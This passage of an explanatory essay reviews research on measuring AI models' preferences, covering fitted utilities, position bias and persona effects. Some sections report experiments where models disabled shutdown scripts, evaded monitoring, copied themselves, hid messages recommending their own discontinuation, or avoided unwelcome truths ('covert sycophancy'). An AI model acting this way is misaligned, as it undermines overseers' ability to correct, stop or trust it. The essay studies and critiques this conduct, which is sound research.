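Descriptive definitions can cover more than economic choices. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines traits such as truthfulness by what a model writes, without reference to its internal states. A measure is a function that scores a set of prompts and responses, for example by the percentage of questions answered truthfully. A trait is a particular score on a measure, and a character is a collection of traits. A model has a trait consistently, for a given source of prompts, if its scores on repeated samples stay close to the score that defines the trait.

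One experiment measured hostility to LGBTQ people by asking models a set of 100 yes-or-no questions 100 times. GPT-4's scores were the lowest and varied the least. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that GPT-4 is less hostile than GPT-3.5, at least on questions of this kind. But a score is calculated from the responses, so it cannot be one of their causes. Anyone who says that GPT-4 answered as it did *because* it is less hostile has gone beyond defining hostility by the score.

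Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Roughly, a model intends its response to bring about an outcome if it would respond differently when the outcome was going to happen anyway. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, the model might suggest aspirin instead. That change suggests the first response was aimed at getting an ambulance. In tests of this kind, larger models tended to show helpful intentions more consistently than smaller ones.

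This definition is more informative than a score because it requires changing the prompt. It shows that a descriptive account can include claims about what would happen if the situation changed. However, it does not identify what in the model causes the behaviour. A model might switch to aspirin because it is trying to help the user recover, or because people who write about emergencies usually do not recommend calling a second ambulance.

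### Tendencies of a character

The tendency may also be real but belong to a persona, the character that the model is writing as, rather than to the model. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions and claims to have an object in mind. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, always one consistent with its earlier answers. The best description may be that it never settled on an object, and that several characters with different objects in mind remained possible until the end.

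The study by Abels and colleagues provides some support for this view. They gave the same three models 24 descriptions of what to value. When the description specified no concern for the partner's payoff, the average fitted weight on that payoff in the games was 0.05, and when it specified concern only for the partner, the average was 0.93. The models' parameters were the same in both cases, so it would be misleading to call these models selfish or altruistic without mentioning the prompt.

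But models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.98 in the game about avoiding losses and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Either something besides the character described in the prompt affected their choices, or the fitted formula does not describe those choices well. When the prompt describes no character, the model still writes as a default one, usually the helpful assistant that post-training made likely. That assistant's tendencies depend on the model's weights and can carry over from one conversation to the next.

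The persona view matters most for prediction when the character could change. If an agent's interest in money belongs to the assistant character, prompting the model to play a monk instead should remove that interest, and prompting it to play a banker may strengthen it. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over a conversation in some settings but mirrored the model's earlier responses in others. A trait that mirrors earlier text looks more like a feature of the character in that conversation.

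### Dispositions to act

Having desires usually requires more than producing text about them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world, and whether models have the kind of robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would give them. They answer yes to the first question, citing research on what models' activations encode. They leave the second open because the evidence on whether models act in stable, goal-directed ways is mixed, though they find some support in studies of models playing games.

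Representing a quantity is different from preferring more of it, though people often confuse the two. A model could represent how much each job pays without having any tendency to choose the job that pays more. A researcher could read the amount from the model's activations, but finding it there would not be evidence of a preference.

The case is easier to make for language agents, which combine a model with a memory and a way of acting. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some of these agents have beliefs and desires according to the leading theories of belief and desire. They draw on an experiment in which 25 characters lived in a simulated town, each with a written memory of its observations and plans. One character, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited others and decorated the café, and some of the guests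 came.

In such an agent, the plan is a sentence in a file that the software feeds back to the model, so a researcher can easily change or remove it. If the researcher deletes every mention of the party and Isabella stops preparing for it, the stored plan was helping to cause her behaviour. That would show that the causal view is right about the agent as a whole. It would show much less about the underlying model, which might have written about any other plan just as readily.

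### What would count against each view

To make these positions easier to compare, the table lists what would prove each one wrong about the same system, an agent that usually accepts the better-paid of two jobs.

| View | What it claims about the agent | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Its choices fit a ranking of jobs | Choices that run in circles, beyond what random sampling explains |
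| Mentalism | An inner state that ranks jobs causes its choices, together with its beliefs | Unrelated mechanisms that produce the choices for different kinds of job |
| Guala's dispositions | It would choose by pay in many situations, given its beliefs about pay | Choices that stay the same when it comes to believe that the other job pays more |
| Intentional stance | Assuming that it wants money predicts its choices efficiently | An equally short description that mentions no wants and predicts better |
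| Traits as scores | It scores high, and steadily, on a stated set of offers | Scores that vary widely between samples of those offers |
| Persona view | The character wants money, and the model is only writing as that character | The same choices when it writes as characters who would refuse the money |
| Desires of a language agent | A goal in its memory or its model gives it a robust disposition to earn | No change in its choices when someone removes the goal |

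Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that internal evidence is irrelevant to preferences needs a separate test, because they could dismiss any discovery about a model's activations as not about its preferences. But their claim is partly about method, and methods can be compared by their results. Suppose one team predicts a model's choices in unfamiliar situations from its past choices alone, and another team also uses measurements of its activations. If the second team keeps predicting reversals in the model's choices that the first team misses, it would be hard to maintain that the model's internals are irrelevant to what it prefers.

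## How stable the measured preferences are

When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a more compact format, Llama 3.1 8B's fitted risk aversion nearly vanished, while Gemma 4 31B's hardly changed. A preference that depends on a prompt's layout does little to help predict anything else. But a preference can be stable in one respect and not in another, and each kind of instability suggests a different explanation.

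| What the researcher changes | What it suggests if the choices change |
|---|---|
| Nothing (she runs the same prompt again) | The preference is weak, and random sampling decides many of the choices |
| The order or labels of the options | The model responds to where an option appears as well as to what it is |
| The wording or layout | The choices depend on surface features of the text, or the new wording means something different |
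| The way of asking, for instance by allowing a neutral answer | The measurement describes the model together with a type of question |
| Whether the model reasons before answering | Quick answers are a poor guide to what the model does after reasoning |
| The persona | The preference belongs to a character that the model writes as |
| The model version | The preference came from the details of one training run, so old measurements may not apply to the new model |

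Passing the first test means little if the software always takes the most probable token.

### Turning choices into scores

Most studies of model preferences use forced pairwise choices. The prompt describes two options, A and B, and tells the model to pick one. After many such choices, the researchers fit a score to each option. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the AI model picks option i over option j is

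P(i over j) = exp(b(i)) / (exp(b(i)) + exp(b(j))),

where b(i) and b(j) are the scores. This is the earlier logit formula with two options, so the log-odds of picking i are b(i) − b(j).

Suppose a model chooses 100 times between each pair of three tasks: writing a poem, fixing a bug and filling in a tax form. It picks the poem over the bug 75 times, and the bug over the form 75 times. Odds of 3 to 1 are log-odds of about 1.1, so scores of 2.2 for the poem, 1.1 for the bug and 0 for the form fit these choices. These scores also predict that the model will pick the poem over the form 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If it does, the three scores reproduce all the results. If it picks the poem only 60 times, no set of scores can match all three rates. The best-fitting scores, which make the observed choices as probable as possible, then predict about 62% for the poem over the bug, 62%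 for the bug over the form and 73% for the poem over the form.

Researchers often convert the scores to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the system will choose the higher-scoring option, and a 100-point lead means a probability of about 64%.

The Thurstone model instead treats an option's utility as varying from one choice to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(i) and variance σ²(i). The probability of picking i over j is

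P(i over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ²(i) + σ²(j))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a variance of 1/2 for every task, a rate of 75% requires a gap of 0.67 between the means. The poem then leads the tax form by 1.35, which gives 91%, almost the same as before. The main difference is that each option can have its own variance. A high variance pulls all of an option's comparisons towards 50%.

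Researchers can model position bias by adding a constant α to the log-odds of picking whichever option comes first. If the poem's score is 1.1 higher than the bug's and α is 2.2, the model picks the poem 96% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 61%, while fitting α as a separate term recovers the 75% implied by the scores. Fitting α can therefore show a clear preference even when the model mostly picks the first option.

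As with the fitted utilities for jobs, no set of scores can reproduce choices that form a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. A much lower rate shows that the choices aren't random, but it doesn't show that the model has values, because a model that always picked the option with more words would also produce almost no cycles.

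### Coherence and capability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted the Thurstone model to choices between 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They tested 23 models, usually running each prompt ten times, and averaged the results over both orders of the options. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, produced fewer preference cycles, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

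Larger models were more consistent in other ways too. The utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these results that value systems "emerge in a meaningful sense".

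They also tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the question. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all of these versions, though every version still forced the model to choose. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on wording. But some of the outcomes were as far apart as an asteroid disaster and a free kayak, and such large differences can keep a correlation high even if many close pairs change places.

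The most striking result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then looked for numbers with equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. Suppose a is 0.2. A gap of 0.46 then produces a tenfold exchange rate, even though doubling the number of lives adds only 0.14 to the utility. An extreme rate can therefore arise because the model barely responds to numbers, with only a small difference between countries.

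Mazeika and colleagues also argue that position bias, such as always picking option A, is a learned way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in both orders, but it consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They also found that averaging the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But a constant push towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the options were close. The example therefore shows that GPT-4o responds to the amount, but it doesn't show that picking A expresses indifference.

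### Allowing a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives across 11 countries, using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

Khan and colleagues may go a little too far in concluding that such preferences are largely constructed in response to the question. A different team found the same unequal ratings using a different forced-choice format, so they are a repeatable fact about GPT-4o. The neutral answer could also be a product of training, since developers have an obvious reason to train a model to say that all lives are equal. Both results fit a model with a slight leaning that shows only when it has to choose. But a slight leaning is much less alarming than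 a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one, and we can infer little from it about how the model would act when it could treat everyone alike.

Neutral answers also affect how closely a model's choices seem to match its stated values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. They got a "stated" ranking by asking each model to compare two values in the abstract, and a "revealed" ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

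When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its preferences in the two was about 0.2. When the researchers let it answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The measured gap for the same model can therefore be large or small, depending on where researchers allow neutral answers.

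Leaving out the neutral answers removes weak preferences, so the rise to 0.7 makes sense if only firm preferences carry over to the dilemmas. The later fall is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left few choices from which to build a ranking. The dilemmas were also imaginary, so even the "revealed" choices had no consequences.

### Other changes of format

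Khan and colleagues tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so random sampling explains little of this shift.

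The same team also had models judge pairs of cover letters that differed only in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of together produced a statistically significant shift on three dimensions. Asking for reasons first also shifted the ratings on three, as did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Changing the number of points on the scale shifted them on five.

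The options here were very different from those in the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. A model has little reason to prefer one of two cover letters with the same content, so the format can easily determine which one it chooses. It would take a much stronger influence to make a model prefer an asteroid disaster to a kayak.

A small test of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this explanation. The models chose between twelve tasks, including inventing a deep-sea creature and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants, but did not carry them out. For both models, each task scored on the same side of "do nothing" whether the model replied in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice, but the size of the score sometimes differed substantially between formats. In free text, both models often refused to choose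 between two harmful tasks, so there was less evidence about how those tasks compared.

The same test also included sequences of two tasks. If the scores measure something like utility, a sequence's score should be close to the sum of its two tasks' scores. Sequence scores did correlate with these sums, but Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. Haiku may prefer to do only a limited amount of work, or the scores may not be additive.

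### Twenty models that had to do the work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten providers choose between two tasks by writing A or B on the first line, then start the task they had picked. The design copies experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. It isn't clear that a long task is a burden for a model, but the design at least connects the choice to an action.

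The first experiment had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 or 40 items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For outputs of the same length, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the 0.58 could be due to chance.

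In the second experiment, each model chose 900 times which of two questions to answer. The researchers used 180 questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that could have prompted what they wrote. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored well below average for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points, and a 600-point gap corresponds to a 97% chance of picking the favourite.

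Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect of particular features across a larger set of 514 questions. The table converts their pooled Elo figures into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one at the reference level.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| High potential for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
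| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because a model that picks another question never has to disappoint the user. However, the models labelled the questions themselves, and a model reluctant to answer a question for another reason might also be more likely to label it uncomfortable. Replacing each model's own labels with the majority label changed the results most for explicit questions and for those with unwelcome answers. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their claim, since a model avoids what it regards as uncomfortable even if other models disagree. A better test would rewrite a question so that the honest answer is good news, and change nothing else.

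The third experiment used 180 assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks. Professional, scientific and technical work scored highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also below average. The software cut the answers off after 300 tokens, but the models were not told about this limit.

Different models often had similar preferences. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.63 for individual questions. For work, it was 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for individual tasks. Models that agreed about broad categories therefore still disagreed a good deal about particular cases.

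Position also had a large effect. On the job tasks, its average size was 417 Elo points for models that never reason first, or odds of about 11 to 1 between two equally attractive tasks. For the others, it was 101 points, or less than 2 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest effect, 964 points in favour of the first task. The favoured position could also change with the material. Mistral Large favoured the second of two questions by 244 points but the first of two job tasks by 716. The Elo scores for tasks and questions exclude these effects, so they aren't enough to predict what a model will pick from a particular prompt.

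Position bias also complicates the finding that more capable models are more coherent. The rate of cycles among the questions fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that had the strongest position biases. For job tasks, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but if weaker models produce cycles because they often pick by position, the trend is poor evidence that values become more orderly with scale.

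### Whether training explains these preferences

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. They point out that developers want models to do dull work, and that nobody has an obvious reason to train a model to dislike real estate. But it isn't hard to think of ways that training could have produced these preferences.

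A longer mechanical list offers more chances to make a mistake. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it will get a list of 80 entirely right about 45% of the time, and a list of 160 about 20% of the time. Training that rewards fully correct answers could therefore favour shorter lists. The researchers compared tedious and creative tasks of equal length, but the risk of error was not equal, because a metaphor can't be wrong in the way a temperature conversion can.

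Leisure questions call for the sort of text that models already tend to write. When Wang and colleagues let the models write freely, a language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The training that made such text likely may also make the models prefer questions that lead to it. As for unwelcome truths, the researchers themselves suggest that training on human ratings may have hidden sycophancy rather than removed it.

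These explanations are guesses, but so is the claim that training doesn't explain the preferences. The study included no base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no access to any. But Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable of the 20 models, so a limited comparison is possible. If the base model already avoided long tedious lists, the preference would probably come from the text it learned to predict. Otherwise, something in post-training must have produced the preference, even if nobody intended it to.

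### Consistency in medical decisions

A ranking of tasks involves little uncertainty about outcomes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh risks consistently. The models read about patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or fever, and about infants with unexplained crying. The model estimated the probability of a condition in one prompt, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

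The researchers looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained these decisions. Suppose the penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of illness is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.9 for diagnosing it, 0.4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model rules it out. At 30%, the expected penalties are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so it defers. At 60%, they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it diagnoses the illness.

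Combined with the model's own probabilities, the best-fitting costs matched from 61% of decisions (Llama 4 Scout) to 82% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning). The costs the models reported themselves matched only 24% to 60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time. A low cost of deferral fits that behaviour, so a high match there can be easy to get without revealing much about how a model weighs the two kinds of error.

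Adding a probability to the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less, as if deferral now had a higher cost. When Yamin and colleagues kept the original costs and put in the correct probabilities, their predictions of each model's improvement had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they fitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. So a model can be fairly consistent within one type of prompt, while its apparent preferences change when the prompt includes a number it could have estimated itself. The researchers note that their method describes behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

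### Which kinds of stability hold up

The evidence for stability is best for strong preferences between very different options. At least in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, these preferences persist when researchers repeat or reword the question. When researchers use a different method to measure them, their direction often stays the same but their size does not, and weak preferences may disappear. Few models have shown stable preferences when the order of the options changes, unless researchers correct for position.

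It is unclear whether reasoning reduces position bias. In Wang and colleagues' study, models that reason before answering had smaller position biases, but Buchanan and Foster found that asking four models to reason made their biases larger. The first study compares different models, and its reasoning models were also more capable on average. The second changes only the prompt, so it is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it covers just one kind of choice.

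A model's measured preferences are largely unstable across personas with different values. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its choices. The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas, but only 0.13 for the Sanders and Donald Trump personas. The default assistant's preferences may still be stable.

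None of these studies was designed to track a preference across successive versions of one model. The agreement between providers' models, perhaps a result of similar training text, gives some reason to expect broad rankings to last. But Wang and colleagues' data include at least one sharp change between versions. On the job tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever option came second by 639 Elo points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured whichever came first by 196. A correction for position that worked for Sonnet 4.5 would have made the measurements of Sonnet 4.6 less accurate.

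## What strengthens and weakens a tendency from outside

Researchers can reword a prompt to check whether a measured preference is stable. They can also change the prompt or the environment one factor at a time to find out what makes a behaviour more or less likely.

A few sentences in a prompt can change a model's behaviour almost completely. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, evade monitoring, copy itself or take other actions that would help with many goals. Each prompt ended with one of two short instructions. One was to put completing the objective first and keep control of the resources needed for it. The other was to be open, comply with human overrides, and not deceive, resist shutdown or self-replicate. A separate model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed behaviour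 of the kind the scenarios invite.

Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model, did so in 81.69% of responses with the first suffix but only 2.82% with the second, about a 150-fold difference in the odds. Safety refusals explain little of this change, since they rose only from 13% to 20%. In most of the remaining runs with the second suffix, the model worked on the task without doing so.

The model may have a weak tendency towards such behaviour that the second suffix outweighs, or it may have no such tendency and simply follow the prompt. We can't tell which from this experiment, partly because Hoscilowicz never ran the scenarios without a suffix. The rate might then have been near 3%, near 80% or anywhere in between.

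Obedience seems to explain much of the size of the shift. The 30B base model, which has had no training in following instructions, fell only from 60% to 25%. But an obedient model can also have a tendency of its own, and we can't infer from its obeying the suffix what it would do without an instruction either way.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the second suffix outweighs a tendency or switches it off. To find out, a researcher could keep that suffix and vary how useful the forbidden behaviour would be for the task. If the tendency is still active, the model should misbehave more often when misbehaving is more useful. But 2.82% is only 2 responses out of 71. (The paper does not explain why its percentages for this model fit 71 scenarios rather than 76.) If greater usefulness doubled the rate, the count would rise from two to four, which could easily be chance. Detecting a change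 of that size reliably would take several hundred responses to each version of the task.

### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues varied the circumstances as well as the instructions. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own initiative against people's intentions or norms. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. A spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI system copying itself elsewhere. In much milder cases, the model might not send an email that the user asked for.

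The researchers built 11 environments of this kind from six basic scenarios, and ran 23 models in them. In each run, they set the factors at random and independently of one another, so that they could separate the effect of each. A few environments had no sensible way to include a particular factor. The researchers call the first six factors in the table strategic. If instrumental convergence is a good guide to how models behave, these factors should matter, because they affect how useful the behaviour would be to an agent with a goal.

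| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario have goals that clash with the model's | Among the largest |
| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent in direction |
| Oversight | Whether people will review the model's actions | Inconsistent, and less often large |
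| Efficacy | Whether the behaviour would achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent in direction |
| Instruction on misalignment | Whether the prompt tells the model not to do what people would disapprove of | Among the largest |
| Instruction on independence | Whether the prompt tells the model to act alone or to consult people | Among the largest |
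| Instruction on reasoning | How the prompt tells the model to think about the task | Fairly consistent in direction |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains | An increase in Anthropic's models, a decrease in Meta's |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | Which label the model puts around its reasoning | Very small |

To estimate the effects, the researchers fitted the formula

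P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂)),

where P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. The effects add up in log-odds, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other factors are.

These relative effects are more informative than the overall rate. The models behaved in an unsanctioned way in 21% of 628,653 runs, but that rate depends on the mix of conditions. Three quarters of the runs included a goal conflict because the researchers expected conflicts to produce more of the behaviour. They had also rewritten the scenarios to elicit it, since the first versions typically produced none.

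Rewriting scenarios in this way can create false effects. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a company plans to replace a model, and the model behaves well. She keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat of replacement and finds that the misbehaviour stops. This looks like self-preservation, but almost any change might have reduced the misbehaviour, because she chose wording that happened to produce it when the threat was there.

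Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To guard against it, they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors, and aimed for revisions that raised the average rate across those combinations. This protection is incomplete because combinations with a goal conflict came up three times as often as those without one, so a revision that worked only during conflicts had a better chance of reaching the final version.

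### How much of the behaviour was strategic

In 92% of the cases where a goal instruction or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in some environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as the researchers had expected. This consistency would be surprising if the effects came only from quirks of particular models or scenarios.

The size of the effect is less certain. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models, but much of it came from one environment, where a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counts as unsanctioned but may well be sensible. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others in which the behaviour could have an innocent explanation,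 the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

They also compared the six strategic factors with the other six by measuring how much each group improved the formula's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units on their own, the others improve it by 50, and all twelve together improve it by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 units if we add them first and 50 if we add them second. Their average contribution is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55%.

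The actual share was slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The share depends on which factors the researchers included and how prominent they made them, so it does not show that half of the behaviour was strategic. For example, goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs of a scenario, while the sign that an action would achieve nothing could be a single line.

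Efficacy, meaning whether the behaviour would achieve its aim, bears most directly on whether models act for the sake of an outcome. For example, a model that holds back an email to keep information from someone has less reason to do so if the user will meet that person later that day. Making the behaviour pointless in ways like this had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the behaviour depends more on the salient parts of the story than on what it would achieve, though they add that the models may have missed the subtler signs that it was pointless.

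The scenarios may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers tuned them to produce misbehaviour and some models wrote that they were, or might be, in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the runs that the researchers checked.

The main analysis cannot show whether one factor outweighs another or switches it off, because the fitted formula allows only for outweighing. Suppose that goal conflict normally multiplies the odds by four but has no effect when the prompt includes an instruction to avoid misaligned actions. Because only 15% of the runs had such an instruction, the fitted effect of conflict would be somewhat below four, and the formula would apply it to every run, including those with the instruction.

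The researchers checked whether efficacy matters more when the model has a goal, lacks oversight or receives particular instructions on reasoning, and found nothing significant. But such interactions could still exist. For a few pairs of models and environments, they estimated how well anyone could predict the behaviour from the full details of the prompt. Even with extra factors added, the formula did only about half as well on average. Some of that gap could come from factors that stop each other from having an effect. The transcripts are public, so other researchers could look for this by adding a term that combines goal conflict and the instruction.

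### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

A model that interferes with its own shutdown may have a tendency to preserve itself. Or it may be easy to lead into almost any behaviour with a prompt written for the purpose, in which case self-preservation has no special role. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by varying whether the model is under threat and seeing how that affects a particular behaviour, such as interfering with people's plans. If self-preservation is the cause, the threat should make interference more likely. If the model is just suggestible, removing the threat should affect its behaviour no more than removing some other part of the scenario.

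Researchers disagreed in 2025 about a third explanation, unclear instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that the prompt included instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

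Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. The rate depended on how clear that instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result, though perhaps not all of it.

Clarifying which instruction comes first can help show whether a model interferes with its shutdown because of a tendency to self-preservation or because its instructions were unclear. A strong tendency should still cause interference after the clarification, but a weak one might not, if the clearer instruction outweighs it. To test for a weak tendency, a researcher could keep the clear instruction and vary what shutdown means, telling the model in some runs that it will restart in an hour and in others that the company will delete it. More interference in the deletion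 runs would suggest that the tendency is still acting.

### Setting a good against a cost

Researchers can also test a preference for more of a good by attaching a penalty to it and increasing the penalty in steps. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), by Keeling and colleagues, did this with a simple game. The model is instructed to get as many points as possible, and it receives 1, 2 or 3 points depending on which number it picks. Picking 3 also brings a penalty of pain, which exists only as a description in the prompt. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which uses the game to study the inside of one model, gives the wording of the penalty as "a momentary feeling of pain". Its stated intensity ranges either from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

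According to a summary in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), most of the models tested were more averse to pain than attracted to pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain on both scales, but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain only when the prompt rated the pain with numbers.

These models are now old, and the results were ambiguous even then. The prompt told the models to want points, so the game did not test whether they would want points without being told to. A model might avoid 3 because people in its training text avoid pain, or because it infers that whoever wrote the prompt regards pain as bad. Keeling and colleagues also saw models treat "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". *Beyond Mimicry* replaced the vague labels with concrete outcomes for the model, such as deletion or time to use as it pleases. That makes it clearer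 what the model stands to lose, but a model could still be writing what people expect an AI to write about its own deletion.

The design can show whether the mention of pain outweighs a model's tendency to seek points or switches it off. If the tendency is only outweighed, a model that avoids 3 should pick 2. If it is switched off, the model should have no reason to favour 2 over 1. Another check would be to keep the pain the same and raise the reward for picking 3 from 3 points to 30. If the model then picks 3 more often, points still influence its choice.

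Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, studied preferences that the prompt had not given to the models. They first asked three Claude models open questions about which topics the models would like to discuss. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often named AI and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to read and answer. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics. Those in the other three were coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, with one kind in each room.

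Each model explored freely in ten sessions. In another ten, entering a room began to cost coins after the model had read four letters. The model received 200 coins to spend. The room with the favourite topics cost 20 coins, the one with criticism cost 2, and the other two cost 10 each. In the last ten sessions, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the room with the favourite topics, 20 for the one with criticism and 10 for either of the others. The table shows the share of letters that each model read in two of the rooms, calculated from the reported averages. Choosing rooms at random would give 25%.

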